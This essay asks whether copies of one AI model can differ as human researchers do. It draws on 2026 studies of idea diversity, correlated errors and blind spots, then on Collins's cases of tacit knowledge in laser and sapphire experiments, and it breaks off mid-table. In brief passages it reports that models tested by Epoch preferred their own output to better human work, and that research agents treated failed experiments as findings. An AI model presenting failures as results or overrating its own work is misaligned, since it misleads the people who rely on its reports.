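# Why human researchers differ from one another, and whether copies of one AI model could differ in the same ways

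## What do copies of one AI model share, and why would it matter?

Human researchers differ in skill, body, equipment, training and personal history, and these differences affect which questions they ask, what they notice and which mistakes they make. A research community explores more than any one member could because its members do not all try the same thing, which philosophers of science call a division of cognitive labour. AI models now do research too, and a company that owns a model can run thousands of copies of it, all starting from the same training. Whether these copies could come to differ from one another as people do is an open question, and the answer affects how much a large population of AI researchers would discover.

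Small populations of this kind already exist. For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open problem in machine learning, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do. The copies reached 97% after five more days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who give the technical account of the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suggest that thousands of copies in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, note that AI agents can already split into copies, give each a subtask and recombine the results.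 They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from societies of agents rather than from a single giant mind. If they are right, how much the members of such a society differ matters a good deal.

### Weights, context and copies

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned about chemistry, grammar or the usual structure of a research paper, though nobody can simply read it off. Later rounds of training reward useful answers. Once training ends, the weights normally stay the same, however much people use the model.

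A copy is one running instance of the model, and every copy has the same weights, number for number. Copies can differ in their context, which is the text, images and stored notes that a copy has available while it works. This might include instructions, a data file or a record of yesterday's failed experiments. A copy may also have tools, which are programs or devices it can operate, such as a search engine or a laboratory robot. Anthropic gave each of its nine copies a separate workspace and access to a forum for circulating findings, a store for code and a server that scored ideas. Context and tools leave the weights unchanged, but fine-tuning is further training that changes them. Fine-tuning one copy on a hospital's records, for example, produces a model whose weights differ from those of all the other copies.

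Two copies with identical contexts can also give different answers by chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely fragment.

Copies of one AI model share everything that training put into their weights, including facts, gaps in those facts, habits of reasoning, and the inclination to try one idea before another. In one experiment, Anthropic gave each copy a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point, such as tools for inspecting a model's inner workings or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. Wen and colleagues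 call this narrowing "entropy collapse". They compared only two teams of nine copies, on a single problem with a numerical score, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

For the same reason, one copy is poor at catching another's mistakes. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training data had a gap around a particular chemical interaction. If the model is asked to criticise its own work, the critic will generally have the same gap.

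Two graduates of the same doctoral programme also share a training, but they bring much else to the work. They have bodies, with hands and senses, and tacit skill, which is knowledge that people use without having put it into words. They work in particular laboratories with particular instruments, and their research communities have their own traditions about what counts as a good result. Their disciplines have taught them to consider some explanations before others. Each also has a life history, which may have led one to care about a disease or a river that the other has never thought about.

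### Useful variety and noise

Differences between copies are easy to produce, since raising the temperature will do it. Whether they help is another matter, and Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, offer a clean way to see why. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 models and split the error of each answer into parts:

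error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, c is the further error shared by all its answers to that question, and u is the remaining random error in a single answer. Averaging the answers of many copies shrinks u towards zero but leaves μ and c unchanged.

Almost all of the variation in error from question to question was in c, the common part. For the median model, c accounted for about 91% of it, and a team of thirty copies improved on a single copy by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the truth for each question, the improvement would have been 74–79%. Raising the temperature made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the team's error by at most about 1%. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest current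 systems.

This kind of noise can be useful. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can write precise formal statements of what a program should do. One model attempted the same 581 problems three times. It solved between 56% and 58% on each run, but it solved 75.6% at least once across the three. Luck alone produced that gain, which could be used because an automatic test could identify the correct answers.

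Useful variety means differences between researchers, beyond random noise, that change which questions, observations or errors the group has. It changes what the group can find, whereas taking more samples from one model turns up more of what that model could already find.

### How many independent estimates do many copies make?

Suppose N copies each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the average correlation between the errors of two copies is ρ. A ρ of 0 means that one copy's error gives no clue to another's, and a ρ of 1 means that they err identically. The variance of the group's average contains N terms of size σ² and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by N². This comes to (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The average is therefore as good as one made from this many fully independent estimates:

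effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used the formula for decades because members of one household tend to answer alike. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply it to repeated answers from a single model and stress that the effective number approaches 1/ρ as N grows but never exceeds it.

| Average correlation ρ | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
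|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 33.6 | about 50 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | about 5 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the correlation ρ between copies is 0.2, 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 5 independent estimators. Adding a million more copies would barely increase that number, but reducing ρ to 0.02 would raise it to about 50.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of one small model roughly match the bottom row of the table. Their ρ describes a whole set of questions and means that two copies tend to go wrong on the same questions, in the same direction. Answers from two different models still correlated at 0.59, so thirty such answers count as about 1.7 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli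 estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of people doing such tasks, but this estimate treats the people as interchangeable and so leaves out any habits that particular individuals share.

A team can lose more from including less accurate models than it gains from making its errors less correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut error by 6.6% compared with the models' own single-model teams, but no mixture did significantly better than a team made up of the most accurate model alone. When a group averages its estimates, a less competent member makes the result worse even if the other members don't share its mistakes.

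The formula also covers only averages, not votes. A large vote among copies settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick show that if this answer is wrong, adding copies only makes the group more likely to return it. They reanalysed 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer appeared among the attempts on 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on only 45%.

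### Shared blind spots in a search

Much research is closer to search than to averaging, because one success is enough as long as somebody can recognise it. If each copy independently has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N copies solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This approaches 1 as N grows if p is above zero, but stays at zero if p is zero.

Suppose 30% of a set of problems lie in a blind spot that all the copies share, and each copy independently has a one in ten chance of solving each remaining problem. One copy will solve 7% of the set, ten copies about 46%, and a hundred copies just under 70%. Adding more copies cannot raise the figure above 70%. Now suppose a second kind of researcher joins them, also blind to 30% of the problems, but with blind spots independent of the first kind's. Only 9% of the problems are then beyond both kinds, so the ceiling rises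 to 91%. If the group can check its answers, the second kind need not be very good, because its failures waste only effort.

The 30% is an illustration, and measured blind spots vary a lot. In older logs that Bay and Yearick examined, 10,000 attempts per problem solved 98–100% of the problems in two mathematics tests. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a much lower plateau in software repair. A small model fixed 67.0% of 500 tasks with one attempt, and produced at least one correct fix on 79.0% with eight attempts and 79.2% with sixteen. They warn that a plateau after sixteen attempts does not prove that the remaining fifth can never be solved.

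All of these tests used existing problems with checkable answers. Researchers also have to think of the questions, and nobody has a record of the questions that a set of copies never raised. Singer and Garzino Demo describe how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers. Most of the field settled on stomach acid, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly disappeared. A few dissenters kept pursuing it until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence for it in 1984. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a more uniform community might have abandoned the idea.

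### Monocultures of knowers and of knowing

The best-known account of how AI could make science more uniform is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024). Their central comparison is to farming, where planting a field with one crop is efficient but makes the whole field vulnerable to a single pest. They distinguish two ways science can become a monoculture of this kind.

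A monoculture of knowers arises when one standpoint, with its values and assumptions, displaces the others. One fear is that scientists will think AI tools have no standpoint, or represent every standpoint, when the tools reflect those of their developers and training data. A monoculture of knowing arises when one approach to asking and settling questions displaces the others. This can happen without AI. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour, simply because questionnaires are easy to put online. Researchers in such a field may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the favoured tool.

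Messeri and Crockett were writing about human scientists who adopt AI tools, but their distinction also fits copies of one model well. Copies come close to being a monoculture of knowers because they are all the same model. Whether they are also a monoculture of knowing depends on what they do. A company could give a thousand copies a thousand different instruments and datasets, and so get many ways of knowing from what is in one sense a single knower. A department of very different people who all run the same kind of regression is a monoculture of knowing but not of knowers.

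Messeri and Crockett doubt that better models or other purely technical remedies can solve the problem. Singer and Garzino Demo answer that uniformity results from design choices, and that developers could build communities of AI agents that differ in their instructions, training data or architecture.

### Three questions for every source of human variety

A difference between researchers counts here only if there is evidence that it changes what they ask, observe or conclude. It helps to know which of these it changes, because a new observation can reveal a blind spot, while a difference in the errors people make lowers ρ.

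People could soon give a copy some of what makes a researcher distinctive, through written instructions in its context, training data, or access to a machine. Other parts may be hard to pass on, either because nobody has written them down or because nobody can.

When separate inquirers pool what they have learned, discoveries spread, but the differences that led to them can be erased. Pooling happens when inquirers share notes, when their records go into common training data, or when engineers merge the weights of separately trained models. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read one another's answers and revise, disagreement within teams fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared stayed the same. A measurement from an unusual instrument remains available after everyone has read it, but a different way of looking at the problem may be lost if every copy ends up with the same notes and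 weights.

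## Is research by AI measurably less varied than research by people?

Most comparisons from 2026 found that AI's research ideas are less varied than people's. The gap was often small, though, and one of the largest comparisons found none for models that reason at length before they answer. Some of the figures come from many runs of one model, which are copies in the sense used here, while others come from mixtures of models from several companies, which probably differ more than copies do.

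### Ideas that start from the same papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas across twelve fields, from medicine to sociology. Each area is a cluster of papers that cite much of the same earlier work. In each run, an agent received five papers from one area and had to propose a research question and a method. Tang and Yang used five language models and five frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps such as criticising a draft or comparing rival hypotheses in a tournament. The instructions emphasised originality, and those in one framework required ideas to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

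To measure variety they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the distance between two texts is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way are at distance 0, and two at right angles are at distance 1. The breadth of a set of ideas is the average distance over all pairs from the same research area.

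The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers from the same areas. They were narrower in eleven of the twelve fields, all but mathematics. It is hard to say how many missed discoveries that 7.5% represents, because nobody knows how much scientific difference a given distance on this measure reflects.

GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models outside the small, freely downloadable class, had the narrowest range of ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. But it was also the only model whose ideas fell among human papers cited about as often as the work that people went on to do. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models closed roughly a third of the gap between models and people.

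Tang and Yang also measured how far each idea moved from its five starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for AI and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. AI's average was lower in all twelve fields, including mathematics. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a later paper counts if it cites any one of the five, even in passing, whereas the agent had to start from all of them.

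AI ideas that departed from the starting papers mostly did so in method. By Tang and Yang's count, 90.4% proposed a method that the five papers lacked, but only 10.5% asked a new question. Tang and Yang give no matching figure for people, and many human papers also apply a new method to an old question.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by the kind of thinking behind them, because ideas about different subjects can take the same approach. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier works that each paper seemed to build on. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed new ideas. Another model then labelled every human and AI idea by the gap it aimed to fill and how it filled it, using seven categories for each.

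Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the central verb of 34.2% of their ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. Human researchers were more likely to find the one component causing trouble and swap it out, and they proposed to "replace" something about ten times as often as the two models did.

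Part of this may come from the task. Chen and colleagues asked the models to look for gaps across a set of papers, which invites an answer that joins the papers together. The human researchers had not been given such a set. However, the models still tended to join things when Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions or replaced the abstracts with full-paper summaries.

### Averaging models and averaging scholars

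A group with a narrow range of ideas is not necessarily less accurate. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, tested this with 25 AI models, 13 professors and 60 doctoral students. Each predicted which academic papers discuss racial inequality, and which discuss gender inequality, from thirteen features such as the type of journal, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them. They chose the five features and three pairs of features they thought most predictive, predicted the direction of each effect, and wrote a theory to explain their choices. The study scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with that analysis, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

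| Prediction task | Average model | Average scholar | Models combined | Scholars combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.013 | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.009 |

On the first three tasks, the average model did at least as well as the average scholar. On the last, both averages were close to random guessing, although scholars who had published on these kinds of inequality did somewhat better, averaging 0.118. Combining predictions helped the scholars more than the models. On single features for race, it raised the scholars' score by 0.173 and the models' by 0.059, which put the scholars ahead. This would be expected if the models' errors were more strongly correlated than the scholars'. The scholars'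 predictions were on average 86% more diverse, and the scholars still gained more when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size.

The human crowd beat the AI crowd by a statistically significant margin on only one of the four tasks, the race task with single features. On the race task with pairs of features, the models were individually so much better than people that they stayed ahead after averaging, though their lead after averaging could be due to chance.

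The written theories differed more than the predictions. By embedding distance, two human theories were about 2.2 times as far apart as two AI theories. A clustering program put at least 92% of the AI theories into a single dense group, but never more than a third of the human ones. Raters who did not know the source rated the AI theories higher, partly because they were more elaborate, but more elaborate theories did not predict any better. When contributors saw the correct answers and could revise their theories, the models rewrote more than the people did, but the AI theories remained just as tightly clustered. Seeing the same evidence brought the human theories about 12% closer together.

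People and models also had blind spots in common, which shows that a varied group can still share an assumption. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 human and AI contributors picked it correctly. In the gender task, every contributor who chose the pairing of female authors with social-science journals got its direction wrong.

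The human crowd was unusually mixed. The students came from operations management, statistics, computing, psychology and several other disciplines, and only 17 of the 73 scholars had published on racial or gender inequality. Some of the variation in their answers presumably came from non-specialists guessing, and averaging removes that kind of variation. The AI crowd was also mixed, with models from seven families, each run once. Answers from 25 copies of one model would probably have clustered even more tightly, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

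### Reasoning models and the missing null hypothesis

The main evidence on the other side comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review), mostly in biology and medicine with some chemistry and social science. From each, they extracted the puzzle and its background but not the authors' hypotheses. They gave this material to 26 models, 19 of them ordinary chat models and 7 reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

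Bao and colleagues measured how each hypothesis differed from its puzzle, so that the subject of the paper would not count towards variety. The chat models' hypotheses clustered together. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more spread out, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. A second embedding program and other ways of simplifying the data gave the same result. However, the measure covers hypotheses for many different papers, so it does not show how much a thousand copies of one model would differ if they all received the same puzzle.

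Scientists also rated AI hypotheses based on their own papers, and 5,259 of the 6,749 who took part gave usable ratings. They judged how new, feasible and probable each hypothesis was, and whether they would pursue it. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, so a varied pool of suggestions can narrow when people choose from it. AI judges were a poor substitute for the scientists. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, and almost all fell in the upper middle of the scale. This is a serious handicap for copies working without people, because a group gains little from varied ideas if it cannot recognise the better ones.

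Even the reasoning models almost never proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does nothing for a disease it was expected to treat. People proposed one in only 0.8% of the papers, and all 26 models did so even less often. When a paper proposed a null hypothesis, there was a 90.6% chance that none of the models did. Web access did not close the gap, and neither would mixing models, because those from eight providers all had it.

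Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the published record. Journals prefer positive results, and much of what scientists know about failure stays in notebooks, rejected grant applications and laboratory talk. Another explanation, that companies train models to please their users, fits less well because versions without this later training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Some authors may also have predicted no effect because they had already seen preliminary results. Their advantage would then come from experience, which a model could not replace by being more imaginative.

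### Why the results conflict

Weak models don't seem to fully explain the lack of variety. Four of the five models that Tang and Yang used were small, and Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models were more varied. But GPT-5.4 was the narrowest of Tang and Yang's five, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made ideas less varied. When they switched reasoning on in two models and changed nothing else, the share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one and from 52.2% to 59.1% in the other. This tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than comparing reasoning models with chat models, which differ in other ways too. But it covers only two models and one task, and neither model was among the strongest of 2026.

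The material given to the models probably matters more. An idea built from five papers will tend to lie somewhere among them, so Tang and Yang's design pulls AI ideas towards the middle of a research area. Bao and colleagues gave each model a puzzle that a scientist had already chosen, so people and models could differ only in their answers. If much of human variety lies in the choice of question, an experiment that supplies the question will not measure it, and the finding that reasoning models match people is compatible with the finding that AI agents seldom ask anything new.

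Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *IdeaTaste* that the way AI agents are set up can greatly affect how varied their research proposals are. They had agents write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature from before 2026, and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. They scored diversity by how little the problem, approach and other parts of a proposal overlapped with those of similar proposals. In machine-learning systems, agents running the model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 16.9% when they chose their own topics, compared with 85.0% for the human papers. Agents that each had an assigned topic and could read proposals from earlier rounds scored 53.3%. The literature these agents read became as varied as what human researchers read, but their ideas were still less varied.

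Much of this extra variety was not very useful. On average, the proposals covered human ideas only 18% as well as other human papers did, and even in populations up to 17 times larger, coverage levelled off far below the human level. A proposal that no human paper resembles could still be a good idea that everybody overlooked, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing their source. The experts rated the proposals with no human counterpart lowest. Experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey seem to have done, but the ratings are still evidence that an idea's distance from other people's ideas is a poor guide to its value.

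The measures also capture different kinds of variation. An embedding mostly reflects subject matter. "This gene affects growth" and "this gene does not affect growth" share nearly all their words, and embedding programs tend to place them close together, although a scientist would regard them as opposites. A set of hypotheses can therefore look as varied as the human set while containing no null hypotheses. Conversely, "integrate A with B" and "integrate C with D" may lie far apart in an embedding but count as one move in Chen and colleagues' categories.

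Finally, all the human figures come from comparing many different people. One scientist who had to produce a thousand ideas would surely repeat some of them. So the results are relevant to what would happen if thousands of copies did the work that thousands of people do now, but they do not show that a model is less inventive than a single person.

### Thirty-two famous problems

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the worry that AI researchers are too uniform. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Generations of mathematicians, with all their differences, had failed to solve these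 problems.

djbinder found no evidence that AI relies on a single technique, such as searching for counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Some of the AI proofs have also seemed new in kind to specialists. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

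So near-identical AI researchers can find what a varied human community has missed, at least in mathematics. The difference between AI and people helped here, and the 32 solutions are what one would expect when a second kind of researcher, with different blind spots, joins the first. A weaker worry remains, because they don't show how a field staffed only by copies would do after the first wave of solutions. Of the top 100 problems, 68 were still open, and nobody knows how many lie in a blind spot that the current models share.

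Mathematics also suits copies unusually well. A proof can be checked, often by computer, so a thousand attempts are worth making even if 999 fail. The problems on djbinder's list came from people, who took decades to decide which questions were worth asking. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas in mathematics almost always addressed the same question as the papers they started from. Li and colleagues suggest that varied starting beliefs matter less where there is one correct answer, as in much of mathematics, than in social science, where several good theories may compete. Mathematics was the only field where Tang and Yang found no shortage of breadth, but they measured proposals by mostly small models, which is weak evidence about proving theorems.

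AI has done much worse at research that has no clear test of success. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

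In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, with six days and $3,000 of model use to investigate it. They then did the same with a second paper. The researchers who wrote each original paper graded the agent's version as if it were a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

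The agents' opening ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within about ten hours. After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach, though AI reviewers kept pointing out the flaws and more than half the money was unspent. A run with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly every failure. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Still, a habit of settling early on an approach would make research by many copies less varied, since copies with similar starting points tend to settle on similar approaches, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

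### What if the copies had separate pasts?

None of these studies tested copies of a model that had each built up long, separate experience. Most of the models read a few pages and answered. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues followed ran the longest, for six days. The people in each comparison had spent years in research. Chen and colleagues say their set-up left out things that human scientists draw on, including tacit expertise, failed attempts, collaborations, reviewers' comments and long-term research agendas.

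The comparisons therefore change two things at once, because people are a different kind of thing from models and have also had different experiences from one another. Either could explain the gap. An experiment could separate the two by placing twenty copies of a model in twenty different laboratories for a year, with each copy keeping its own notes or receiving its own fine-tuning. All of them would then be given the same five papers, and twenty fresh copies and twenty scientists would do the same task. If the experienced copies differed from one another much more than the fresh ones did, and their unusual ideas held up when tested, separate experience would explain a good part of the human advantage.

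Li and colleagues found that professors' theories were no more varied than doctoral students'. This is at most weak evidence that extra years in research do little to make people differ, because ten of the thirteen professors worked in psychology and organisational behaviour, while the students came from ten different disciplines. The professors' narrower range of training could have hidden any variety that the extra years added.

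## Why do written instructions often fail to pass on a research skill?

Chen and colleagues listed tacit expertise first among the things their comparison had left out. The idea goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which Thornton (2013) discusses in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, is that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. Thornton points out that Polanyi's remark could mean that people never manage to say everything they know at once, or that some of what they know cannot be put into words at all. The difference matters a lot for an AI model that learns largely from text. Knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down could reach every copy as soon as somebody does, while knowledge that no words capture would have to reach them some other way.

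### Seven laboratories and one laser

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying how scientists pass on such knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes physicists' attempts to build a new kind of laser. A gas laser works by sending electricity through a gas, and physicists wanted to raise the pressure of the gas to get more power. At higher pressures, though, the current tends to jump across in a single spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian government laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for a spark to form and sending them across the tube rather than along it. It announced its "transversely excited atmospheric" laser, or TEA laser, in 1970. The apparatus cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

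In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The British physicists had plenty to read. *New Scientist* carried a short note in January 1970, a more detailed journal article followed in June, and about thirteen papers citing that article came out every quarter. There were also preprints and internal reports. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way.

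The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. One visit was often not enough, and physicists went home, built a laser that failed, and then phoned or went back. Two of the attempts that scientists described to Collins relied on a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

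Secrecy was part of the problem. The universities were competing, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, knowing that the visitor would not think to ask about the important details. But openness would not have solved the problem, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One told Collins he had four theories of how the device worked, all contradicting each other.

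In one laser design, the electrodes, the metal parts between which the current flows, had a special curved shape. The laboratory that supplied the design passed on the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the metal had to match it very closely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked. The equations were fine, but nobody had said how little precision the electrodes required, and Collins estimates that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

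Collins told an even simpler story in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it in a burst. On a circuit diagram, a line connects the capacitor to the top electrode, but the line's length doesn't show how long the wire should be. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the electrode. The laser would then fail because a long wire has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame, and would have built a similar frame. The wire would then be short enough, even if the physicist didn't know that its length mattered.

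Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe the bench and the frame as two traditions, which physicists only later explained in terms of inductance. Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit knowledge, because the people who copied the frame knew nothing about the wire and merely reproduced it. That is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but the physicists who copied the frame could still do something that careful readers of the diagram could not, and they had learned to do it from a visit.

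Collins studied seven laboratories and one new device, which is a small basis for conclusions about science in general. He chose the laser partly because it was so new that nobody could have learned the skills to build it as a student. He did not claim that building it without contact was impossible. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so somebody could presumably have reinvented it.

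### The ringing crystal

Collins's later study of a measurement on sapphire is a better test in one respect, because the experts were trying hard to teach. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, tells how a group at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire crystal goes on vibrating. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q:

Q = π × f × τ

Here f is the number of vibrations per second and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The Moscow group reported values of Q up to 400 million, which at that frequency means a τ of about 53 minutes. Before 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured a Q of more than about 50 million, which means a τ of just under seven minutes. The result mattered to physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors, because mirrors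 made of a high-Q material would add less noise to the signal.

Anything that touches the crystal drains energy from it, so the measured Q depends on the apparatus as well as the sapphire:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus)

If a Western crystal was as good as Moscow's best, a reading of 50 million meant that seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the thread holding the crystal, the clamp holding the thread, or the remaining air. A clumsy experimenter would therefore get a low value, and it was hard to get a high one by accident. But Western physicists could also explain their failure in other ways, since the Russian crystals might be special or the Russian results might be wrong.

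The first successful repetition in the West came about twenty years after the first Moscow measurements, and groups at Stanford, Caltech, Perth and Glasgow spent some of those years trying. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Moscow group, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never got a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to ask what was wrong, Checkhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

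The Glasgow physicists nevertheless kept believing the Moscow results. They had watched Checkhov correctly predict which changes would make a reading better or worse. In June 1999, during another week-long visit, they finally measured a Q above 100 million. A Glasgow physicist who was there later repeated the measurement at Stanford without Russian help.

In a working paper of the same title, Collins (2000) describes what the Glasgow group had learned. They had been hanging their crystals on steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine Chinese silk. The Moscow group had already written in a book that the thread needed a film of fat, such as pork fat, where it touched the crystal, but they could not specify how much. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov showed the Glasgow group how to hang the crystal first on a thick, greased thread,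 which left a thin ring of lard, and then rehang it on a fine thread that sat in the ring. His quicker method was to run the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked only for people with the right sort of skin, and the Glasgow group began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

The Glasgow physicists also learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same value. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. This was practical because he used a weaker vacuum for trial runs, which halved the time each one took to prepare.

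Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and we can't tell from this case how large that part was, because no comparison group had the same crystals, silk and extra year but no visitor. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian results using tungsten wire. Contact with Moscow was evidently not the only way to succeed, though other groups took a long time to find another.

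### Knowledge that might be written down, and knowledge that might not

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass to each other when they meet but leave out of written reports. All but the last of the examples below come from the crystal and the laser.

| Kind | Why it is missing from the instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | The weaker vacuum that Moscow used for trial runs |
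| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise the learner needs to hear it, and the learner does not know to ask | The very short thread on which Checkhov hung the crystal |
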